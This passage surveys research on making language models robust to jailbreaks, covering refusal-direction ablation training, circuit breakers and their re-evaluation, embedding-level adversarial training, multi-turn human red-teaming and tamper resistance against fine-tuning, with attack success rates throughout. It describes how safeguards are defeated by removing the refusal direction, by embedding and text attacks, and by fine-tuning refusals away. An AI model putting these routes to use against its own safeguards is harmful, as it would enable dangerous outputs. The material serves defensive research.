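In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) measured how successful prompts from each of four text attacks shifted the activations of three models. On average, the shifts pointed roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

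Their defence, ReFAT, therefore uses removal of the direction as a cheap imitation of a jailbreak. Every four training steps, it runs the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recomputes the direction at each layer. For each harmful request, it removes the direction from all layers with probability $q$ and trains the model to refuse anyway:

$$L=-q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x,\,H-R)\big]-(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x,\,H)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

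$H$ stands for the activations at all layers, $H-R$ for the same activations without the refusal direction, and $y$ for the refusal. The last term again trains on harmless requests. Because training often removes the refusal direction, which is the most obvious signal of harm, the model has to learn to rely on other signals. In ordinary use, the trained model runs normally, with nothing removed from its activations.

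ReFAT needs no gradient search. According to the paper, it takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per example, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT.

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to defend against text attacks, but they also tested their models against an attack on activations, the level at which they trained. The table shows how often removing the refusal direction produced a harmful answer, averaged over three automated judges.

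| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | Not tested |
| CAT | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| LAT | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Training against small changes to embeddings or activations gave only modest protection against this change to activations. On Mistral, R2D2, which had trained only on strings, did better than CAT. On Gemma, CAT did worse than plain refusal training. The LAT comparison is less controlled because it uses a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, with its own training data. Still, robustness to one kind of internal change evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to another, even when both require the same access.

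ReFAT's own figures overstate its robustness for the opposite reason, since the test repeats the attack used in training. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible change. They found that shifts along the refusal direction, taken from the last few layers, lowered the model's preference for refusing more than nearly all of 99 random shifts of the same length. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1.6% of its length along any given direction, so almost all random vectors are poor attacks. A gradient search might find a much worse change than the refusal direction. In their tests of text attacks, GCG succeeded on 13.3% of requests to the Llama model with ReFAT, compared with 10.4% for removing the direction, so by the containment argument the removal test had not found the worst change.

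Some of the strings that still worked led the model to answer in Italian or in slang. ReFAT computed its direction from instructions in ordinary English, and Yu and colleagues recommend a more varied set of instructions.

### Simulating more than one kind of harmful answer

The failures in Italian and slang are an instance of a wider weakness. Successful jailbreaks can make a model comply directly, play a role, write code or switch languages, but these defences train against a narrower range of behaviour. LAT trains against a fixed harmful answer for each request, and removing the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral narrowness" in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* and propose a method that uses no example of a harmful answer.

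Their simulated attacker works with 64 directions $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$, each of length one. It adds a direction, multiplied by a fixed strength $\lambda$, to the activations of every token at layer 10 and measures the resulting change at layer 20, where the model is closer to deciding how to respond. Averaged over eight harmful requests, this change is a vector $c_k$. The 64 averages form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attacker adjusts the directions to maximise its nuclear norm:

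$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}}\ \lVert C\rVert_*=\sum_i \sigma_i(C)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $C$, which measure how far its columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Suppose two directions each cause a change of length 1 at layer 20. The nuclear norm is about 1.41 if the changes are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The attacker therefore gains by making the changes different from one another, and also by making each one large and consistent across requests.

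The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under each of these interventions. On harmless requests, a penalty keeps the trained model's token probabilities close to the original model's, even while an intervention is active.

This objective rewards any large change at layer 20, whether or not the answer becomes harmful. In a ten-step run that Chen and colleagues traced, 17% of answers counted as harmful at the start, and the share was between 62% and 72% from the third measurement onwards. About a third of the simulated attacks from then on produced no clearly harmful answer, though the harmful answers became more varied in meaning.

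Chen and colleagues tested whether variety was responsible for the gains by training versions of Qwen2.5-7B with a single targeted direction, with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions, and with all 512. The last two were about equally robust and clearly better than the first. They conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions. The experiment supports this only in part, because no version used 64 similar directions, and the single-direction version also used a different objective.

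Optimising the directions together takes 0.012 seconds per direction, compared with 0.85 for targeted LAT, but requires more memory. The method also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 5.6% to 12.5% on Qwen and from 10.0% to 19.5% on Llama 3, though the other latent methods raised them more on both models.

Chen and colleagues present the method as a defence against text jailbreaks and test it on seven kinds. At the activation level, they report only how unlikely a refusal became under the method's own interventions, and give no success rate for an independent attack. They acknowledge that adding a vector covers only straight-line changes near the original activations, while real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated paths.

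### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models without a simulated attacker. They reasoned that a harmful answer depends on certain internal states, whatever prompt leads to it, so the defender needn't anticipate the prompts if training makes those states unusable.

Their main technique, representation rerouting, compares two copies of a model. One stays frozen, and the other learns through a small set of additional weights. Both process a batch $x_s$ of harmful text and a batch $x_r$ of text on which the model should keep its behaviour. With $h$ for the activations of the frozen copy and $h'$ for those of the other, the loss is

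$$L=c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h(x_s),h'(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 at the start, when the copies are identical, and 0 when their activations are perpendicular. The maximum stops the training from pushing the cosine below 0. The second term penalises changes on the text to be preserved, such as harmless conversations and, for Llama 3, proper refusals. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its initial value while $c_r$ rises from zero to that same value. The team applied the loss at layers 10 and 20.

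A model that reliably refuses rarely enters harmful states, which makes those states hard to train on. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from many training examples and left only the harmful answer, so that the model learns to react to its own harmful text after refusal has failed. When they gave the trained Llama model the opening of such an answer, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's before it generated any text. Models trained this way typically continue with a refusal or incoherent text.

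The method has no perturbation set, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee adversarial training aims for. Its protection depends on which harmful answers the training data covered. Models trained on one category of harm were usually most robust in that category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

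Zou and colleagues declared an unusually ambitious threat model, claiming robustness to a wide range of unseen attacks. These included attacks on embeddings and activations, which they used to approximate a worst case, and they tested both. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of attacks on the input embeddings from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral-7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. For attacks that steered activations along directions related to refusal, the rate fell from 73.7% to 6.2% on Mistral and from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama.

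As an alternative, Zou and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to monitor its activations and stop harmful answers. The classifier let through 13.0% of embedding attacks on Mistral and 12.2% on Llama, close to the circuit-breaker figures. They note that the attacker in this test did not know about the classifier or optimise against it.

One published comparison should have raised doubts about the embedding test. On the Mistral model with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests using only fluent text, while the embedding attack succeeded on 15.7%. Embedding attacks include every text attack, so the strongest one would have succeeded on at least 23.3% of requests, and the search had missed attacks that were known to exist.

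### The circuit-breaker re-evaluation

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding test on the same two models, using a better-tuned attack but giving the attacker no more access than before.

| Test at the embedding level | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
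| Better-tuned attack | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better-tuned attack, several answers judged per request | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the first, because it changes the quality of the search but keeps the number of chances the same. The third row also counts a request as broken if any of several answers is harmful. Repetition alone could explain much of that last increase. If each answer independently had a 57.2% chance of being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful 98.6% of the time.

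Judging several answers to each request is still reasonable for this attacker, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can generate as many answers as they like and keep the best. But judging more answers makes it more likely that the judge will wrongly mark one as harmful, and one such error is enough to count the request as a successful jailbreak. Schwinn and Geisler therefore checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

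Schwinn also co-authored CAT, a rival approach. The test refutes the claim that circuit breakers are robust to unlimited embedding attacks, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the alternatives, because it broke other models too. The containment argument extends this result to activations, so the low success rates for steering, 6.2% and 8.7%, cannot be close to the worst case either. The argument doesn't settle whether circuit breakers are robust to text attacks.

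Schwinn and Geisler add that this threat model matters mainly for open-weight models. Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker paper describes the attack as "an unrealistically strong threat model". That is a fair objection for a hosted chatbot, but not for the two models in the test, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker with the weights could also fine-tune the model.

### Limited and unlimited changes

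CAT and LAT limit the size of the attacker's changes, and the target-free method fixes their size in advance. The embedding attacks on circuit breakers had no such limit. If an attack within the limit succeeds against a CAT model, the training has not provided the robustness it was designed to provide. A successful unlimited attack doesn't show this, because its changes can be larger than those the training was designed to cover.

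A limit on the size of changes makes sense for images, because a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person. But nobody looks at embeddings, and an attacker with the weights has no reason to keep the changes small, so the limit mainly makes training manageable. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that its shape is also somewhat arbitrary, because a limit on straight-line length treats all directions alike, while activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When they adjusted the limit to this natural variation in an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, the model forgot less thoroughly but lost less of its general ability.

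Schwinn and Geisler doubt, with good reason, that robustness to unlimited embedding attacks is achievable. An attacker who can freely choose ten embeddings of 4,096 numbers each has 40,960 numbers to adjust, with a gradient for every one. To withstand every combination, a model would have to behave safely on inputs unlike any text it has processed, while still answering ordinary questions. Training can sample only a small part of that space. This doesn't prove that robustness is impossible. A model that refused everything or had no harmful knowledge would be perfectly robust, but a useful model with that knowledge still in its weights is much harder to protect.

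An unlimited test can also easily produce a low success rate by accident, because larger changes do not always make answers more harmful. When Chen and colleagues increased the strength of their interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, the answers became more harmful up to a strength of 15. Beyond that they became less harmful, though still more varied, probably because the changes disrupted the model's ability to write coherent text. A careless attack with no limit can overshoot in the same way and make a fragile model look robust. When an unlimited attack mostly fails, a poor search is the likelier explanation, so it makes sense to improve the attack before crediting the defence.

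## Whether embedding-level training stops text jailbreaks

Developers of embedding-level and activation-level defences mostly use changes to the model's internals as a stand-in for text attacks. The containment argument doesn't guarantee that the resulting robustness extends to text, but early experiments found large gains against text attacks. Later experiments with a wider range of attacks found that the gains depend heavily on the kind of text the attacker sends.

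### The original results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested continuous adversarial training (CAT) on 40 HarmBench requests, and Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. The table shows success rates before and after training for three text attacks: GCG, which optimises suffixes; PAIR, which produces fluent prompts; and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by altering and recombining them.

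| Defence and model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| CAT, Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| CAT, Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| CAT, Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral-7B | 88.7% → 11.2% | 93.4% → 0% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | 44.5% → 2.5% | 3.7% → 0% | 18.7% → 7.5% |

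Neither method trains on any of these attacks, so the falls in the first two columns are good evidence that robustness can carry over from internal changes to text. CAT also stopped attacks that look nothing like a small shift in embeddings. For example, filling the prompt with 64 example conversations worked on every request to Mistral before CAT training and on none afterwards. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of prefill attacks on Mistral from 95% to 4.9%, with almost no loss on a standard test of conversation. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations, and reported that no text attack succeeded against it.

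The exception is PAIR, whose success CAT barely reduced on Mistral and did not reduce at all on Phi-3-mini. Zephyr and Mistral share a base model, but Xhonneux and colleagues trained Zephyr with a larger radius, 7.5% of the average embedding length instead of 5%, which may explain part of the difference in their results. CAPO, their variant without harmless training data, reduced the success of all three attacks on Phi-3-mini to zero.

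Some of the robustness came from refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of a set of harmless commands written in the style of HarmBench before CAT, and 65% after. Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions after training, up from none.

An independent test also suggests that latent adversarial training (LAT) reduces text jailbreaks. *MixAT* attacked the LAT-trained Llama-3-8B model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. GCG succeeded on none of the requests, compared with 47.5% for the original Llama model, and PAIR succeeded on 20%, compared with 67.5%.

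### A theory of why it could work

Fu and Wang (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their setting, the prompt holds $N$ solved examples, each a vector $x_i$ and a number $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a new vector without its number. The model isn't given $w$, which is the same throughout the prompt, and has to work out the missing number from the examples.

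The model is a transformer with a single layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. An embedding matrix $W^E$ turns each $x_i$ into an embedding. During training, the attacker can move the embedding of every solved example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up to $\rho$, in imitation of a jailbreak suffix. So the model trains against changes to embeddings and faces changes to inputs, as a CAT model does. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under the test attack satisfies

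$$\mathcal{R}\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\mathcal{O}$ omits constant factors. The radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the bound. If there are two singular values, both equal to 1, and the suffix is short enough for the first bracket to be about 1, the fraction is 2 without adversarial training, 1 at $\epsilon=1$ and about 0.12 at $\epsilon=2$.

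However, the singular values also result from training and may change with $\epsilon$. If they all double when $\epsilon$ doubles, the fraction stays the same. The relevant quantity is the radius relative to the size of the embeddings, which is how Xhonneux and colleagues set theirs.

The second term, $\mathcal{O}(1)$, doesn't shrink, and the formula for the trained model suggests why. For a fixed embedding matrix, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero has learned nothing from its examples, but it can't be misled by them either, just as a chatbot that refuses everything can't be jailbroken.

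This setting differs considerably from a chatbot. The proof covers a simplified training objective and particular starting weights. Its inputs are random vectors, which, unlike tokens, can change by any small amount, and an attack succeeds by making the model output a wrong number rather than a harmful answer. The test attack resembles a suffix, but nothing in the setting corresponds to rewriting the whole request. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some carry-over to suffix attacks but provides little evidence about paraphrases. Lowering the upper bound on the error also doesn't prove that the error itself is lower.

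Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with CAT and tested each against four suffix attacks and two attacks that rewrite the prompt. Success rates fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56% to 12.2%. But on ordinary instructions, a judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to an older reference model's 91% of the time before training and 16% after, so the trained model was hardly usable. All these runs used the same radius, 0.05, so they support CAT but don't test the predicted effect of changing the radius.

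The bound suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. On Vicuna, the preference rate rose from 37% with plain CAT to 65%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16%. On Llama 2, PAIR's success rate fell from 13.4% to 4.6% at about the same usefulness. On Llama 3.1, the penalised version was considerably less useful than plain CAT. The penalised versions also gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which alone could have made some models more useful, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

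### The same models against more kinds of text

*MixAT* makes the main case that robustness carries over only partially. It tested defended models with plain harmful requests and six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, the related method TAP, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and persuasive paraphrases, in which a language model rewrites the request using techniques such as appeals to emotion or authority. The paper's main measure is the at-least-one attack success rate (ASR) over all seven tests, which suits an attacker who can try several methods and needs only one to work.

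The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. "Paraphrase training" means training the model to refuse persuasive paraphrases, without any changes to embeddings.

| Training | GCG suffixes | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | Human-written | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 45% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrase training | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
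| CAT | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% |

R2D2, which trains on GCG-style strings, stopped every optimised suffix but failed on 65% of the paraphrases. Paraphrase training stopped nearly all the paraphrases but failed on 55% of the suffixes. Both models have the same at-least-one ASR, because an attacker only has to choose the method the developer did not train on.

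CAT did well against suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks but much worse against fluent prompts written for the particular request, though it trained on none of these. This is probably because a suffix leaves the original request in place, while a paraphrase replaces most of its tokens and lands far outside the training radius. No single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of the 40 requests, but together the attacks succeeded on 28 (70%).

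The pattern is stronger in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. With CAT, GCG succeeded on 5% of requests, and AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks each succeeded on 2.5% or less. TAP succeeded on 62.5% and PAIR on 72.5%, and at least one attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests. A developer who had tested only the first three attacks would have considered the model almost secure.

All these figures come from the first 40 HarmBench requests that don't concern copyright, because running GCG on all 240 would have taken six days per model on one processor. Each request therefore accounts for 2.5 percentage points. If the 40 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 82% for CAT's at-least-one ASR and from 7% to 29% for MixAT's. The intervals don't overlap, but they are too wide to rank methods that differ by a few requests.

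Attack results also vary from run to run. When the MixAT team repeated five attacks on the same CAT model, the at-least-one ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%, and PAIR alone ranged from 5% to 42.5%. On all 240 requests, without GCG and the human-written jailbreaks, the at-least-one ASR was 56%. The 70% in the table is therefore probably high, though a rate above 50% is still poor for a defence. This variation also makes PAIR scores hard to compare between papers. For R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues report 60% in a table and 40% in their text, while *MixAT* reports 7.5%.

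Testing CAT only with prompts developed on another model would have missed much of its vulnerability. The MixAT team trained its own CAT version of Zephyr and attacked it with PAIR. Prompts developed on the undefended Zephyr succeeded on 15% of requests, compared with 55% for prompts developed against the CAT version itself.

LAT did less well when the MixAT team tried to reproduce it. The released Llama-3-8B model had an at-least-one ASR of 40%, the best result for any earlier defence on that model. The team could not reproduce this result with the public code, and their own LAT version had an ASR of 67.5%. On Zephyr, small gains in robustness greatly reduced usefulness. Their most robust LAT version still had an at-least-one ASR of 52.5%, and it scored 22.9% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, slightly worse than guessing. LAT's good results on text may therefore depend on settings that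 the released code doesn't capture.

### Training around paraphrases

MixAT, the method, tries to combine the strengths of the two kinds of training. It first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase and then searches for the most damaging small change to the paraphrase's embeddings. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal{N}_{MixAT}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta\ :\ x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

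where $x'+\delta$ stands for the embeddings of the paraphrase after the change. CAT searches one small ball around the original request, and MixAT searches a ball around each paraphrase. On a number line with the request at 0, one paraphrase at 1 and a radius of 0.1, CAT covers the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and MixAT covers the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. By default, half of MixAT's training batches use paraphrases and the other half use the original requests, so the model trains on both intervals.

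A simpler combination, DualAT, alternates between unaltered paraphrases and embedding changes around the original request. In the example, it covers the first interval and the single point 1. MixAT had a lower at-least-one ASR than DualAT at eight of the nine shares of paraphrases tested. Across all nine, the rate ranged from 5% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 15% to 72.5% for DualAT. Moving the centre of the embedding search therefore seems to add robustness beyond what the paraphrases provide.

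MixAT's at-least-one ASR on Zephyr is 12.5% in the paper's text but 15% in its main table. The lower figure matches a test that left out the human-written jailbreaks. The 15% figure includes them, as do the results for the other defences, so it is the one to compare. On other models, MixAT's ASR was 25% (Llama-3-8B), 15% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 7.5% (Qwen2.5-32B), compared with 82.5% to 92.5% for CAT. Mistral-7B was much harder to protect, with an at-least-one ASR of 52.5% under MixAT, and GCG alone succeeded on 40% of requests.

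The attacks need to be generated against the model as it changes during training. Generating them all in advance on the original model raised the at-least-one ASR from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. This agrees with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that training on a fixed set of attacks gives weak protection.

Training Zephyr cost an estimated $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. MixAT took longer per step than CAT but ran for 300 steps instead of 760. A CAT run of about the same length as MixAT's had an at-least-one ASR of 75%, so the shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's advantage. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training mix halved the at-least-one ASR on Zephyr to 7.5% and raised the cost to $80.

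The larger drawback is over-refusal. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that sound suspicious, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The original Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the MixAT version 74% and the CAT version 50.8%. MixAT did worse on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, answering only 40% on each, fewer than CAT on either model. Results also varied with the random seed, and three MixAT runs on Zephyr answered between 62.8% and 88.4%. Zephyr trained on paraphrases answered 94%, so most of the over-refusal seems to come from the embedding attacks.

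### A new attack in 2026

MixAT's low at-least-one ASR may hold only for the attacks it was tested on. Hu and colleagues compared it with other defences on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. They generated several answers per prompt and counted an answer as harmful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5. Their attacks were GCG, PAIR, many random surface variations of each request, repeated plain requests, and prompts that a second language model wrote to fit a given harmful answer. Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to prompts of this last kind. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the version of MixAT that also trains on GCG suffixes.

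| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Plain requests, repeated | Generated prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
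| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

The generated prompts, an attack that requires the same access level as PAIR, broke every earlier defence on at least 77% of requests. Without them, this test would have been another success for embedding-level training, with MixAT slightly ahead of DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG had an at-least-one ASR of 5% in its developers' test and 75% in this one. The judge, the requests and the number of answers also differed, but the results for each attack leave little doubt that the new attack accounts for most of the change.

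The test favours DAT, which was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the attack that separates it from the rest. Its 36% may not hold against another new attack, as MixAT's 15% did not. The CAT model in this comparison also differs slightly from the original, because Hu and colleagues trained it without the loss cut-offs or the limit on the size of the embedding changes.

In the "generated prompts only" row, Hu and colleagues left out the embedding attacks. That model resisted generated prompts better than DAT did, but random variations still broke it on 88% of requests. Adding embedding attacks reduced this to 0%. Embedding-level training therefore protects against text jailbreaks, mainly suffixes and altered spellings that stay close to a prompt the model has trained on. It protects much less against requests in substantially different words, for which the choice of training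 prompts matters more.

Another experiment supports this reading. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated training prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts at test time fell from 54% to 22%. But when they trained on 16 prompts that had mostly failed to jailbreak the original model, the success rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt, so the wording of the training prompts evidently matters more than their number.

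Training with better coverage still made the model less useful. The original Llama model answered 66% of XSTest requests by this team's scoring, while the CAT, MixAT and DAT versions each answered about 46%. The circuit-breaker version answered 67%, so it appears to have lost no usefulness, but its developers had used XSTest in training.

### Conversations with human attackers

All the attacks discussed so far either come from programs or reuse fixed jailbreaks, and most use a single message. Zou and colleagues limit their main claim for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B over several turns. The defences were circuit breakers, Cygnet, LAT and DERTA, the last of which trains the model only on its outputs.

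The testers had no more access than an ordinary chat user. They could not see output probabilities or activations, or use prefill, though they could adjust how random the answers were. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. A second person reviewed every apparent success, and a language model then discarded some that reviewers had accepted, so the success rates are conservative.

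On the three defences with public weights, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Two of the automated attacks used gradients from the defended model, so the human testers did better with less access. On Cygnet, the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, and on a further 7.1% only after the circuit breaker had triggered. Li and colleagues left the 7.1% out of the main result because Cygnet's chat site would have ended the conversation at that point.

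Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Some testers complained that the defended models were frustrating to use. Particular words, even in harmless questions, could make the circuit-breaker model produce gibberish, after which the conversation usually couldn't be recovered.

It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the extra turns, because the testers were also people instead of programs, several of them could try the same request, and they could change course after each reply. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated success rates. About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but nobody asked the testers to try a single message, which might have worked for some of the same requests.

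Human testers broke Cygnet more often than the ordinary circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet had looked safer under automated attack. A developer who relies on automated text attacks can therefore misjudge which of two defences is stronger, as well as how strong either one is.

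## Defences against changed weights, and how jailbreak defences fare there

The testers who broke the defended Llama models in conversation did not change the weights. Someone who downloads a model can train it further until it stops refusing, after which plainly worded harmful requests work without a jailbreak. A few defences address this attacker directly. Most jailbreak defences do not, but researchers have tested several of them against fine-tuning.

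### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss on some task, $L_{task}$. Let $L_{ref}$ be the loss on refusing harmful requests, which is low in a model that refuses reliably. After one small step of size $\eta$, it becomes approximately

$$L_{ref}(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{task})\approx L_{ref}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{ref}\cdot\nabla L_{task}$$

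A fine-tuning step strengthens refusals if the gradients for the task and for refusing point in similar directions, and weakens them if the gradients point in opposite directions. Training on harmful requests with compliant answers makes the gradients nearly opposite by design. With harmless examples, whether refusals get stronger or weaker depends on the data, and nothing in the training objective stops them from weakening. A customer who fine-tunes a model only to improve its legal work can therefore make it less safe.

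*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning on passages from books made models more willing to give harmful answers, with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score after this training was 0.35. The researchers had searched for the most harmful training settings, so an ordinary customer's fine-tuning would probably do less damage.

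*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, offers an explanation for why refusals disappear so easily. It cites Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning often adds only a small local change, or "wrapper", around abilities that remain in the model. Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so the ability to answer harmful requests may survive underneath it. The survey connects this with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. If refusing depends on a few directions in the activations, an attacker needs to change little to remove it.

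The attack also takes little compute. It can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for harmless customisation, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, so that $W'=W+BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

### Training against a simulated fine-tuner

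Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended adversarial training to attacks on the weights. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), is designed to resist an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for something like 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude attackers who could use a large fraction of the computing power needed for the original training, because they could train their own model without safeguards. They also exclude jailbreaks that leave the weights alone.

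TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which may be refusal training or, in the paper's main application, unlearning, which removes knowledge useful for building weapons. Unlearning alone gives little protection, since Che and colleagues undid state-of-the-art versions within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

The second stage has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the developer measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The developer then discards the copy and repeats the process with another simulated attack. The objective is

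$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{attack\sim A_{train}}\Big[L_{TR}\big(attack(\theta)\big)\Big]+\lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

where $attack(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and $A_{train}$ is the set of attacks used in training. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{TR}$ is high if the attacked copy is unsafe. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between safety and usefulness. $L_{retain}$ is the usual loss on harmless text plus a penalty for activations that move away from those of the starting model.

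This formula averages over sampled attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues' formula takes the maximum over the permitted attacks. Even a perfect solution would therefore guarantee only good average resistance to the attacks in $A_{train}$, and one of them could still succeed.

A toy example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$ and the attacker's loss is $\theta^2/2$, which is smallest at zero. If each step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to zero, then after 64 steps, the length of TAR's simulated attacks in its original implementation, the weight is $0.9^{64}\theta$, or about $0.001\theta$. The attacker ends up in almost the same place wherever the developer starts. Real losses have a far more complicated shape, and TAR searches for starting points from which fine-tuning stalls or goes wrong.

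Computing the outer update exactly would require tracing how each starting weight affects the weights at the end of the simulated attack. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, as if changing the starting weights changed the final weights by the same amount. In the toy example, the true ratio of final to starting change is 0.001, but TAR would use 1. This approximation makes training computationally practical, but the update may point in a poor direction after a long simulated attack.

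Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of $L_{TR}$ mattered a lot. An earlier approach aimed to maximise the attacker's own loss, but the model learned to make that loss explode only in the attacker's first few steps, and it stayed low at later ones. For weapons knowledge, TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. During training, this eventually worked against the simulated attacker at every step. For refusals, TAR uses a preference-optimisation loss.

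### Two simpler defences

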